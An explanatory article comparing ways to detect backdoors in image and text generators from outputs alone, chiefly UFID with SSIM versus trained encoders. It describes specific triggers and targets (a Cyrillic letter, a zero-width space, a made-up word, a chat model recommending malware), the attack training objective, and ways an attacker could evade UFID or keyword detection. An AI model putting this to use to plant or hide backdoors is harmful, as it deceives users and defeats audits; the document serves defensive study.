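# Detecting backdoors in generative AI from outputs alone: trained encoders and model-free measures compared

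## What is a backdoor in a generative model, and what can a defender see of it?

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On every other input the model behaves normally, so ordinary use and testing don't reveal the backdoor. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the target, which is the output, or the change in the output, that the trigger is meant to cause.

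Attackers usually plant backdoors during training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues published BadNets, which targeted image classifiers (models that sort pictures into categories). They added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class.

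Generative models, which produce images or text instead of labels, can carry backdoors too. The Rickrolling attack works on Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts. Its trigger is the Cyrillic letter о, which looks the same as the Latin o. In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) set up the attack so that a prompt with only Latin letters produced the picture it described, while the same prompt with a Cyrillic о produced a drawing of a bird with blue eyes.

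In a hypothetical text example, somebody fine-tunes a chat model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) and uploads it to a public repository. The model handles recipes and arithmetic well, but when the prompt contains a certain nonsense phrase, it recommends a piece of malware. The phrase is the trigger and the recommendation is the target. NIST cites working backdoors in translation and question-answering systems, some with triggers as small as a single character.

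Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks on diffusion models (image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step), write the known attacks as one training objective. The attacker adjusts the model to minimise

α × (error on triggered text) + β × (error on triggered noise) + γ × (error on clean inputs).

Each error is a squared difference between what the backdoored model produces and what the attacker wants, which is the target for triggered inputs and exactly what the original model would have produced for clean ones. The weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. Rickrolling sets them to 0.1, 0 and 1, which puts ten times as much weight on clean behaviour as on the trigger. Backdoors are hard to notice because the clean-input term trains the model to pass ordinary tests.

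### Why a generator is harder to check than a classifier

A classifier has a short list of possible output labels. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it has ten, and a backdoor has to send triggered images to one of them. A defender can check each label in turn, or alter an input slightly and see whether its label changes.

A generator has no such list. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, a detection method for text-to-image models, distinguish four kinds of target:

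- A fixed image. In an attack called VillanDiffusion, adding the made-up word "mignneko" to a caption produces the same picture of a cat, whatever else the caption describes.
- An object. The BadT2I attack uses an invisible character, the zero-width space. A prompt that contains both this character and the word "motorbike" yields a bike, and the rest of the scene follows the prompt.
- A patch. The attacker's pattern appears in an otherwise normal picture. It can fill one part of the image or lie faintly over all of it.
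- A style. A second version of Rickrolling turns whatever the user asked for into a black-and-white photo.

Lin and colleagues built a fifth kind of backdoor, in which the trigger adds an object and leaves the original content unchanged. Guan and colleagues also count whole classes of images as targets, such as any picture of a horse, and abstract concepts, such as erotic images.

An image backdoor produces the same output each time only if its target is a fixed image. A backdoor that swaps motorbikes for bikes can give pictures as varied as those of a clean model, so a defender who does not know the target has nothing obvious to look for. The range of possible targets is even wider for text, where the target can be any string. Triggers can also take more forms, since they may be in the prompt or in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Lin and colleagues warn that, for these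 reasons, conclusions drawn from classifiers may not apply to diffusion models.

### Who can see what

How much a defender can do about a backdoor depends on how much of the suspect model (the generative model under examination) the defender can read. With black-box access, the defender can only send inputs and read outputs. Token-probability access applies to language models, which write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and choose each one according to a set of probabilities. With this access, the defender sees some of those probabilities as well as the text. With white-box access, the defender can also read the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output.

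Many writers use "grey-box" for any access between black-box and white-box, but they mean different things by it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes token probabilities, limited views of the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the word for access to server logs and system prompts. Server logs and system prompts don't help much with the methods compared here, so the narrower term is more useful.

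A customer who buys access to a model through an API always has black-box access, and the provider decides whether to offer more. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes a setting that returns the log probability of each chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives, but users report that newer models lack it. One developer found that it worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned nothing on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Another posted the error message that Google's servers return for previews of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes a similar message for reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. A detector that needs these probabilities can therefore work on a provider's old model but fail on its replacement.

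Li and colleagues assume that platforms offering someone else's model, like their users, cannot see its architecture or weights. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the typical company that deploys a third-party model has its own logs and prompts but neither the weights nor the training data. By contrast, a repository that stores the weight files could open them.

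Auditors vary most in how much access they have. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, assign white-box access to a company's internal teams, grey-box access to trusted third-party auditors, white-box or grey-box access to regulators, and black-box access to outside researchers. Charnock and colleagues find that in practice companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this depends on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues also cite earlier research in which black-box methods proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

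A user who downloads a model has full white-box access to its weights but may not know what to look for in them. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a user who has no training data, no clean copy of the weights to compare against and no idea of the trigger phrase. It tests a method that treats the downloaded model as a black box and uses only its text output. Black-box detection is therefore relevant even to people who have the weights.

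Black-box methods also require the defender to have some prior data or knowledge. Guan and colleagues use 20 inputs known to be clean to set the score threshold for raising an alarm. Li and colleagues assume that the defender knows which types of attack exist, though not which one is present. The text-only method for downloaded models needs some way to recognise malicious output. Each requirement is modest, but a defender who cannot meet it cannot use that method.

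### Checking an input or checking a model

Input-level detection takes place while a model is in use. The detector tests each input for a trigger and blocks the input if it finds one. UFID, which Guan and colleagues built for diffusion models, works this way. Model-level detection takes place before anyone relies on the model and checks whether it contains a backdoor. Guan and colleagues give Elijah, another defence for diffusion models, as an example.

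An input-level detector receives the trigger whenever the backdoor is used, because the attacker has to send it. A model-level detector has to find the trigger or classify the model without it. The method for downloaded language models tries to come across the trigger by repeatedly feeding the model's output back in as its next input, so that the text drifts towards the data used in fine-tuning. A false alarm at the input level blocks one harmless prompt, but at the model level it can lead someone to discard a good model.

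Lin and colleagues, however, use "model-level" for defences that remove a backdoor, which is a separate task from detecting one. Some text defences check individual words rather than the input as a whole. ONION, which *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes among earlier methods, looks for suspicious words by deleting a token and measuring how much more or less probable a language model then finds the remaining text.

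### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Detectors differ in what access they have to the suspect model and in whether they contain a trained model of their own. These two properties can occur in any combination.

UFID makes small changes to an input, has the suspect model generate an image for each variant, and measures how similar the images are. It comes in two versions. One measures similarity with SSIM, the structural similarity index, a fixed formula that compares brightness, contrast and structure in two images. The other uses CLIP, a trained encoder. An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers reflecting its content, and similar images should have similar embeddings. Both versions examine only the suspect model's outputs.

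| What the detector reads of the suspect model | No trained model of its own (model-free) | A trained model of its own (model-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | UFID with SSIM | UFID with CLIP |
| Weights or activations | TERD | Activation probe |

TERD reconstructs the trigger of a diffusion model and needs the model's weights. A probe is a small classifier that a defender trains on the suspect model's activations. Probes are a general tool for inspecting models, and detecting backdoors is one use.

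The term "model-free" comes from Guan and colleagues, who apply it to SSIM because the formula involves no pre-trained encoder. Here, "model-based" means that the detector evaluates outputs with a trained model of its own. The term does not imply that the detector reads the suspect model's weights.

BlackMirror uses only the pictures that the suspect model produces. The probabilities it uses for the answers "yes" and "no" come from the detector's own vision-language model, a model that takes an image and text and answers in text, so it doesn't need access to the suspect model's token probabilities. Li and colleagues call their method training-free because it requires no new training. It is still model-based, since it runs on two models that other people trained.

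### Counting hits and false alarms

Most detectors score each case, and the defender flags cases that score above a threshold they choose. Suppose a detector scores 200 prompts, half of which contain a trigger, and the scores fall into three bands.

| Score | Triggered prompts | Clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 |
| Middle | 20 | 15 |
| Low | 10 | 80 |

If the defender flags everything in the high and middle bands, the detector catches 90 of the 100 triggered prompts, so its recall (the share of triggered prompts it flags) is 90%. It also flags 20 of the 100 clean prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are triggered, is 90 out of 110, or 82%. Flagging only the high band raises precision to 93% and cuts the false-positive rate to 5%, but recall falls to 70%.

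AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. There are 10,000 such pairs in the table. The triggered prompt scores higher in 8,250 of them and ties in 1,450, so the AUC is 0.90. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

A high AUC does not guarantee a good detector in practice, because performance also depends on the chosen threshold. Guan and colleagues report that a version of UFID had an AUC of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.67 against one attack on CIFAR-10 images. Recall was low because the threshold was in the wrong place, even though the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly.

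Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common triggers are. Li and colleagues put triggers in half of their test prompts, as in the table above, but real traffic would contain far fewer. If the detector that flags the high and middle bands received 100,000 prompts, 100 of them with a trigger, it would catch 90 of those and also flag 19,980 clean prompts. Its recall and false-positive rate would be unchanged, but only about one in 223 flagged prompts would contain a trigger. For a filter that runs all day on mostly honest users, the false-positive rate is therefore the first measure to check.

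Detection rates per prompt and per model can differ widely. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* reports recall of 19.2% per starting prompt, but its method found backdoors in five of the six models. This is possible because a model-level detector can try many prompts and needs only one to succeed. Ten independent tries at 19.2% each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. Tries on the same model are not independent, though, and if one prompt fails to reach a backdoor, the others may fail too.

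## How can outputs be compared without a trained model?

UFID blocks an input if slightly changed versions of it produce images that are too similar. A fixed formula such as SSIM can measure that similarity, and comparable formulas exist for text.

### UFID step by step

Guan and colleagues test each input in five steps:

1. UFID makes several variants of the input, four by default. An unconditional diffusion model takes no prompt, only random noise, so UFID adds a little more noise, multiplied by 0.01. For a text-to-image model, UFID appends a random phrase from a pool of unrelated ones, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
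2. The suspect model generates one image from the original input and one from each variant, which makes five images.
3. UFID scores the similarity of every pair of images. Five images form ten pairs.
4. UFID averages the ten scores.
5. If the average exceeds a threshold, UFID rejects the input. Otherwise the user receives the image that the model made from the original input.

To set the threshold, the defender takes about 20 clean inputs and has the suspect model generate one image from each. The defender then calculates each image's average similarity to the others and uses the highest average as the threshold.

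This rule may flag clean prompts because the 20 images come from unrelated inputs, while the five images under test come from variants of one input. If a clean prompt is about a boat, all five images will probably show a boat, so they may exceed the threshold.

The rule also depends on a single extreme value. Guan and colleagues found that results became steadier with more clean samples but slightly worse with very many, which they attribute to noise in the samples. A simpler explanation may be that the highest value in a large group tends to be higher than in a small one, so extra samples can raise the threshold until UFID starts to miss triggers.

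### Why a trigger keeps the images alike

UFID relies on the trigger surviving the perturbation. In attacks on unconditional models, the attacker blends a pattern into the starting noise, such as the picture of Hello Kitty used in TrojDiff. The pattern is still there after UFID adds faint noise, so each variant also triggers the backdoor and produces the target. The same is true of prompts. If somebody types "a boat on a lake, oil painting" with a Cyrillic о in "oil", the letter is still there after UFID appends "Iron Man", and a model with the Rickrolling backdoor produces the blue-eyed bird for both versions.

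A clean prompt contains no trigger to keep the output the same, so the image changes with the appended phrase. One variant may produce a boat with Iron Man on board and another a boat with a dishwasher.

For unconditional models, clean images probably vary mainly because DDPM, the type of diffusion model used in these tests, draws fresh noise at every step of generation. Two runs on exactly the same input would therefore give different images. Guan and colleagues again argue that a small perturbation greatly alters a clean image, but noise with a weight of 0.01 barely changes the input, raising its variance from 1 to only 1.0001. Some other samplers add no noise after the start. With one of those, clean variants might look nearly identical, and UFID would need a stronger perturbation to tell them from triggered ones.

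An attacker who knows about UFID could also try to make the trigger fragile. Suppose a backdoor responds to a made-up word only when that word ends the prompt. Appending any phrase would then switch the backdoor off. The original prompt would still produce the target, but the four variants would produce ordinary images, so the average similarity would be low.

UFID's main assumption, as Guan and colleagues state, is that triggered images are more alike than clean ones. They add that UFID performs worse when the attacker's targets are as varied as clean images.

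### An example with five images

Suppose a defender tests one clean prompt and one prompt with a trigger. For each, image 1 comes from the original prompt and images 2 to 5 come from its variants. The similarity values in this example are invented.

| Images compared | Clean prompt | Triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
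| 2 and 3 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.94 |

If the 20 clean samples gave a threshold of 0.66, UFID would reject the triggered prompt and let the clean one through.

The formula published by Guan and colleagues differs slightly from this mean. They call the score "graph density" because the images can be drawn as points and the similarities as lines between them. They add up the similarities of all pairs and divide by |M| × (|M| − 1), where |M| is the number of variants. With four variants, the divisor is 4 × 3 = 12, although there are only ten pairs, so the two prompts score 0.45 and 0.78 instead of 0.54 and 0.94.

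Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same. But it can change which inputs UFID flags, because the threshold is an ordinary average. With a threshold of 0.80, UFID would flag the triggered prompt at its mean of 0.94 but not at its printed score of 0.78. Even five identical images would score only 10/12, or 0.83. Dividing by the number of pairs instead would fix this in a detector built from the paper.

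### The SSIM formula

Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced SSIM in 2004 to judge how much a process such as compression had damaged an image. SSIM compares two images one small window at a time. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, write the score for each window as the product of three terms:

brightness = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

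contrast = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

structure = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean pixel values of the window in the first and second images. The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the pixel values vary around those means. The covariance σ₁₂ is positive if bright pixels in one image line up with bright pixels in the other, and negative if they line up with dark ones.

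The brightness term is 1 if the two means are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The contrast term does the same for the standard deviations. The structure term is almost the same as the ordinary correlation coefficient and runs from about −1 to 1.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical study of the formula, gives the usual constants as C₁ = (0.01 × L)², C₂ = (0.03 × L)² and C₃ = C₂ / 2, where L is the range of possible pixel values. For ordinary images L is 255, so the constants are 6.50, 58.52 and 29.26. They prevent division by zero in areas of a single colour and reduce the effect of very faint variation.

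The standard window is 11 × 11 pixels, and pixels near its centre count for more. It moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the final score is the average over all positions. On a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image, there are 22 × 22 = 484 positions. Venkataramanan and colleagues point out that the order of the two images doesn't affect the score, and that it reaches its maximum of 1 only if the images are identical.

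A window of four equally weighted pixels in a row is enough to show how the terms behave. The first patch has the values (50, 50, 200, 200), where 0 is black and 255 is white. Its mean is 125 and its standard deviation is 75. The table compares it with five other patches.

| Second patch | Change | Brightness | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 200, 200) | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
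| (90, 90, 240, 240) | Brighter | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| (100, 100, 150, 150) | Less contrast | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| (200, 50, 50, 200) | Stripes moved by one pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (200, 200, 50, 50) | Mirror image | 1 | 1 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

The mirror image has the same mean and standard deviation as the first patch, so its brightness and contrast terms are both 1. But every bright pixel lines up with a dark one, which makes the covariance −75², or −5,625. The structure term is therefore (−5,625 + 29.26) / (5,625 + 29.26) = −0.99.

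The moved stripes are more relevant to backdoors. If an image consists of stripes two pixels wide, a viewer would hardly notice a sideways shift of one pixel. Yet the shift lowers the SSIM from 1 to about 0.01, because half the bright pixels now line up with dark ones, which makes the covariance zero.

### Where SSIM and the eye disagree

SSIM is very sensitive in dark areas. The formula gives a score of about 0.62 for a completely black image and one in which every pixel has a value of 2, although *Understanding SSIM* notes that the difference is hard to see. Two nearly white images with the same difference score almost 1.

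SSIM can overstate similarity in smooth areas. *Understanding SSIM* compares an image that fades from black to white with its mirror image. When the images are 256 pixels wide, the structure term is 0.86, even though one gets lighter from left to right and the other gets darker. Pixel values change so little within a window that the constant C₃ outweighs the negative covariance. A defender using SSIM may therefore overestimate the similarity of unrelated clean images with smooth backgrounds, such as skies or studio walls.

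SSIM can also miss changes in colour, because people often convert images to greyscale before applying it, and many colours turn into the same grey. With the standard conversion, pure red and a medium green both become a grey of about 76. *Understanding SSIM* includes a pair of photos in which a red door and red shutters differ visibly between the two, but SSIM barely registers the change.

Scores also depend on the software. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared common implementations and found that FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, uses an 8 × 8 window that moves four pixels at a time. Others use 11 × 11 windows, and some shrink large images first. A threshold from one program may not suit scores from another, so a defender should use the same program and settings to set the threshold and compute the scores.

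### Which image backdoors should SSIM catch?

Wang and colleagues designed SSIM to compare two versions of the same image, whose pixels line up. UFID compares images that the suspect model generates separately, and their pixels line up only if something forces them to. SSIM should therefore work best against a backdoor with one fixed target image, because the five images would be near copies of one another and most windows would score close to 1. Guan and colleagues tested UFID on several such attacks: TrojDiff can produce Mickey Mouse, BadDiffusion produces a hat, and VillanDiffusion produces a cat.

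An attacker might still lower the score by making the copies slightly imperfect. *Understanding SSIM* describes two copies of one image with opposite checkerboard patterns added, making each pixel 6 levels lighter or darker. The copies look the same to a person, but many of their windows score below 0. A backdoor that added faint, changing noise to its target could have a similar effect, especially on flat backgrounds.

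SSIM should do much worse when the target is a type of object. A second version of TrojDiff produces horses, which differ in pose, size and position. Where one image has a dark leg, another may have bright grass. The covariance between the two images is positive in some windows and negative in others, so the average similarity is not much higher than for clean images.

A third version of TrojDiff falls in between. It produces handwritten sevens from MNIST, a standard collection of white digits on black. The strokes vary, but most of the background is the same black in every image, so windows there score 1. SSIM should therefore detect the sevens more easily than the horses, and Guan and colleagues report accuracy figures for UFID with SSIM that follow this order.

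These predictions also depend on how varied the clean images are. A model that generates only centred portraits puts the eyes and mouth in roughly the same place each time. Its clean images would already have a fairly high SSIM with one another, so the gap between their scores and those of the triggered images would be smaller.

Whether SSIM can detect Rickrolling may depend on the generator's starting noise. The attack's trigger makes the model's text encoder encode every prompt variant as the same request for a blue-eyed bird. Different starting noise still produces different birds, so SSIM should miss the resemblance. If the service lets the defender fix the starting noise, the birds could come out almost identical. Fixing the noise would also make clean images more alike, though probably by less, because their prompts still differ.

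SSIM on greyscale images is a poor choice for detecting the black-and-white version of Rickrolling. The images this attack produces all lack colour, which distinguishes them from clean images, and converting to greyscale removes that difference.

*Understanding SSIM* describes CW-SSIM, a variant that compares wavelet coefficients instead of pixel values. These coefficients are numbers that describe the pattern around each point. CW-SSIM is less sensitive than SSIM to small shifts and rotations, so it could help if a backdoor places its target slightly differently each time, but it would not match images of two different horses.

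A simpler formula might do about as well as SSIM on fixed targets. *Understanding SSIM* cites Dosselmann and Yang, who found that SSIM was closely related to the mean squared difference between pixels on a range of images. The R², which is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, was between 0.93 and 1. Both measures compare pixels in the same position, so both should fail when an object moves.

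### Comparing text

A defender could apply the same procedure to a language model by sending it several variants of a prompt and comparing the answers as strings of characters. Four common methods compare strings without a trained model.

Exact match checks whether two strings are identical, so a single extra comma counts as much as a completely different answer.

Keyword search checks whether an answer contains words from a list. It ignores the context of those words and misses answers that express the same idea in other words.

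Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. A program works it out by building up from shorter pieces. For the first i characters of one string and the first j of the other, it takes the smallest of three totals:

- the distance for i − 1 and j characters, plus 1 for a deletion
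- the distance for i and j − 1 characters, plus 1 for an insertion
- the distance for i − 1 and j − 1 characters, plus 1 if the next two characters differ

Edit distance copes well with small additions, but it ignores meaning.

Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length have different characters. It is the closest text counterpart to comparing images pixel by pixel, and it does not account for words that have moved. If the answers differ in length, the defender has to cut the longer one to match.

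The table compares four answers with "The file is safe", which has 16 characters. The last column covers only the first 16 characters of each answer.

| Answer | Same meaning? | Exact match | Contains "safe" | Edit distance | Different positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file is safe. | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| OK. The file is safe | Yes | No | Yes | 4 | 14 |
| The file is harmless | Yes | No | No | 6 | 3 |
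| The file is unsafe | No | No | Yes | 2 | 4 |

By edit distance, "unsafe" is closer to the original than "harmless", even though "unsafe" reverses the meaning. Searching for whole words would exclude "unsafe" but still miss "harmless". Adding "OK." at the start has little effect on edit distance but changes 14 of the 16 positions, much as moving the stripes by one pixel sharply lowered their SSIM.

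String measures should work well if the target is a fixed string, such as a particular link or command. They should miss a backdoor that makes a model recommend the same product in different words each time. Similarly, SSIM can recognise a fixed image but not a type of object.

Consistency is weaker evidence of a backdoor in text than in images. A clean language model may answer "8" to every variant of "What is 5 plus 3?", and a UFID-style detector would then raise a false alarm. Some models also give the same answer whenever they receive the same prompt, as *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* found with Granite 4.0, one of its six models. A defender therefore has to vary the prompt and should compare the answers with answers to similar clean prompts.

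Keyword search can examine a single answer, so it does not depend on consistency between answers, but the defender needs some idea of what the target output will contain. In the same study, the backdoored models respond to a trigger with the name of a type of attack, such as data exfiltration, which makes the target unusually easy to search for. A real attacker would be more likely to choose working malicious code or a misleading recommendation.

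Even so, the search raised two false alarms in 1,185 answers from clean models, both with Llama 3.2. In one, the model listed "surveillance cameras" among the uses of image recognition. In the other, it wrote a science-fiction story about an AI that watched a population. The study suggests requiring suspicious words to appear in a more specific pattern instead of on their own. This would reduce false alarms but also make the search easier for an attacker to evade.

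Keyword search can also miss a backdoor that has worked. The study found no sign of the backdoor in Gemma 3, and one of several explanations given in the study is that the model's earlier safety training kept it from printing the bare label. In that case, a trigger could have changed the model's answer without producing any of the words on the list.

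## What does a trained encoder add, and how much depends on the choice of encoder?

SSIM compares pixels in the same position, so it usually gives a low score to two pictures of horses in different poses. An encoder can give them a high score because its embeddings depend more on what an image contains than on where each part lies. How well this works depends on how the encoder was trained. In tests of UFID, some encoders detected a backdoor that SSIM detected poorly, while others did little better than chance against attacks that other encoders detected easily.

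### From two images to one score

UFID's default encoder is a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32, which turns each image into 512 numbers. The base version of DINOv2, another encoder, produces 768. *One Model for All* (2025), a paper on generating pictures of people in different clothes, uses both encoders and compares the results in the usual way, with cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, the formula is

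cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

The numerator multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two embeddings, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

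Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per image, and gave (4, 3, 0) for a horse facing left, (3, 4, 0) for a horse facing right and (0, 3, 4) for a boat. Each embedding has length 5. The two horses score (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96, while the left-facing horse and the boat score 9/25 = 0.36. Doubling every number in one embedding would not change these scores, because the formula divides by each embedding's length.

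In UFID, cosine similarity between embeddings takes the place of SSIM, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The change should make little difference against a backdoor with one fixed target image, because identical images score 1 on both measures. An encoder can help only when triggered images differ in their pixels but share some content.

### How training shapes the score

Guan and colleagues tried nine encoders from three families. Most are vision transformers (ViTs), networks that process an image as a grid of patches, so the families differ mainly in what they learned from.

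The ImageNet ViTs learned to predict category labels for photographs. To do this, a network has to produce similar internal values for all photos in a category, whatever the pose or background. Its training doesn't require it to preserve differences that don't help with labelling, and doesn't cover kinds of picture that ImageNet lacks.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, according to *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for detecting backdoored inputs to encoders. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions. If two pictures of horses both have the caption "a horse in a field", training pulls their embeddings towards the same point. But a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. *DINOv2* (2023) gives this as a reason to learn from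 images alone, and describes an encoder trained on 142 million images without captions. Encoders of this kind learn, for example, to give matching outputs for different crops of one picture.

*One Model for All* uses CLIP to check whether two images have the same meaning, and DINOv2 to check whether they share structure and fine detail.

Another problem is that UFID uses CLIP to compare images with one another, although CLIP learned to compare images with text. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) reports the same problem in a related task, recognising AI-generated images. Its method measures how much an image's embedding changes when the image is altered, which worked well with DINOv2 but poorly with CLIP. CLIP's performance became comparable to DINOv2's once the method instead measured the change in the image's similarity to text.

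### SSIM and the encoders on the same attack

Guan and colleagues tested SSIM because UFID otherwise needs a pre-trained encoder, which a defender may not have. They tested it on the Mickey Mouse, sevens and horses versions of TrojDiff, using models that generate CIFAR-10 images. Horses are one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They tested the encoders on the same three attacks and on two attacks on text-to-image models.

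The table gives the AUC for each. Where a family has several encoders, it shows the lowest and highest.

| Measure | Mickey Mouse | Sevens | Horses | VillanDiffusion | Rickrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ImageNet ViT (2 encoders) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.64–0.68 | 0.66–0.68 |
| CLIP (4 encoders) | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.97 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.89–0.94 |
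| DINOv2 (3 encoders) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.84–0.87 |

SSIM matched every encoder for the fixed picture and was almost as good for the sevens. An encoder clearly helped only for the horses, where SSIM had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the smaller CLIP transformer and 1.00 for the base DINOv2.

SSIM's result for horses is still well above chance, even though pixels in different horse images rarely match. One likely reason is that UFID averages ten comparisons for each input. Horse images may be slightly more alike on average than random CIFAR-10 images, perhaps because the horse tends to stand in the middle with grass below. Averaging would make that small difference easier to detect.

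On horses, the gap between the best and weakest encoders was larger than the gap between the weakest encoder and SSIM. Two CLIP models, the smallest convolutional one (ResNet-50) and the large transformer, tied for last at 0.88, which is 0.04 above SSIM and 0.12 below the best DINOv2. Encoder size did not predict performance. The large CLIP transformer did worse than the smaller one on horses, VillanDiffusion and Rickrolling, and ResNet-50 was the best of all nine encoders on both text-to-image attacks.

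Small differences in this table deserve little weight because each attack was run with one target, and another backdoored model might give different results. Chance in the choice of inputs matters less, since Guan and colleagues used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs for attacks of this kind, enough that it would shift an AUC of 0.84 by only about 0.01. They also report two sets of figures for what appears to be the same CLIP encoder. AUC for horses is 0.98 in one set and 0.97 in the other, while recall for Mickey Mouse is 0.94 and 0.87. AUC therefore seems fairly stable, but a difference of several points in recall may not reflect a real difference between encoders.

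The comparison supports the conclusion that SSIM is enough for a fixed target and that an embedding is better when the target is a class the model also produces normally, but only for small images from a model without prompts. It includes only one such class, so it cannot show how much better an embedding is in general. SSIM may work better or worse on horses than on ships, which often have plain sky above and water below.

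Guan and colleagues did not test SSIM on faces either. When the target was a class from the training data, UFID with its default encoder had an AUC of 0.96 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, compared with 0.98 on CIFAR-10. SSIM's AUC might drop more, since eyes and mouths already line up in clean portraits.

### The encoder that failed on prompts

The gap between encoders was largest on text-to-image models. For VillanDiffusion and Rickrolling, Guan and colleagues compared the encoders on Stable Diffusion models trained with Pokémon pictures and captions. The ImageNet ViTs, which had been nearly perfect on CIFAR-10, fell to between 0.64 and 0.68, which means they ranked about one pair in three wrongly. Guan and colleagues write that UFID works well with different encoders, but it did not work well with the ImageNet ViTs on these models.

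They attribute CLIP's steadier performance to how well it generalises from its training. The type of picture probably matters too. CIFAR-10 consists of photos of animals and vehicles, which are close to the photos an ImageNet ViT is trained on. Pokémon are drawings of invented creatures that belong to no ImageNet category. An ImageNet ViT might give many different Pokémon similar embeddings, so that clean images look nearly as consistent as triggered ones. The test cannot confirm this, because the attack, the generator and the type of picture all changed together. Testing the ImageNet ViTs on ordinary photos from a text-to-image model would help separate these effects.

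The failure on VillanDiffusion is more surprising than the one on Rickrolling, because VillanDiffusion's target is a single picture of a cat. Five exact copies would have a cosine similarity of 1 with any encoder, and no clean input could score higher. An AUC of 0.64 therefore implies that many of the triggered images were not exact copies, or that most clean batches also scored about 1. Imperfect copies seem more likely, because the triggered images had an average similarity of 0.94 when Li and colleagues ran UFID against VillanDiffusion. Appending a phrase to the prompt may change the picture slightly or occasionally stop the trigger from working.

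SSIM could do better or worse than an encoder here. Imperfect copies of the target would hurt it, since a slight shift in the cat's position can sharply lower the score. But images generated from variants of a clean prompt usually share a subject, which raises their CLIP similarity but has little effect on SSIM if the subject moves from image to image. Ignoring the subject could therefore be an advantage when the target is fixed. The CIFAR-10 results don't show which effect is larger, because those models take no prompt.

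### Good ranking, bad threshold

DINOv2's large transformer had an AUC of 0.99 on the horses, but Guan and colleagues report a recall of only 0.65 and a precision of 0.80. These figures can differ because AUC measures only the order of the scores, while recall and precision also depend on the threshold the defender chooses.

Suppose all clean inputs score between 0.1 and 0.4, and all triggered ones between 0.6 and 0.8. The encoder separates the two groups perfectly, so the AUC is 1 whatever threshold is chosen. A threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes, but a threshold of 0.2 flags most clean inputs, and a threshold of 0.7 misses many triggered ones.

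UFID's threshold comes from 20 clean images, and the defender has no triggered examples to check it against. The scale of the scores also varies between encoders, so a threshold that suits CLIP may be much too high or too low for DINOv2. An encoder can therefore rank inputs almost perfectly and still perform badly in use.

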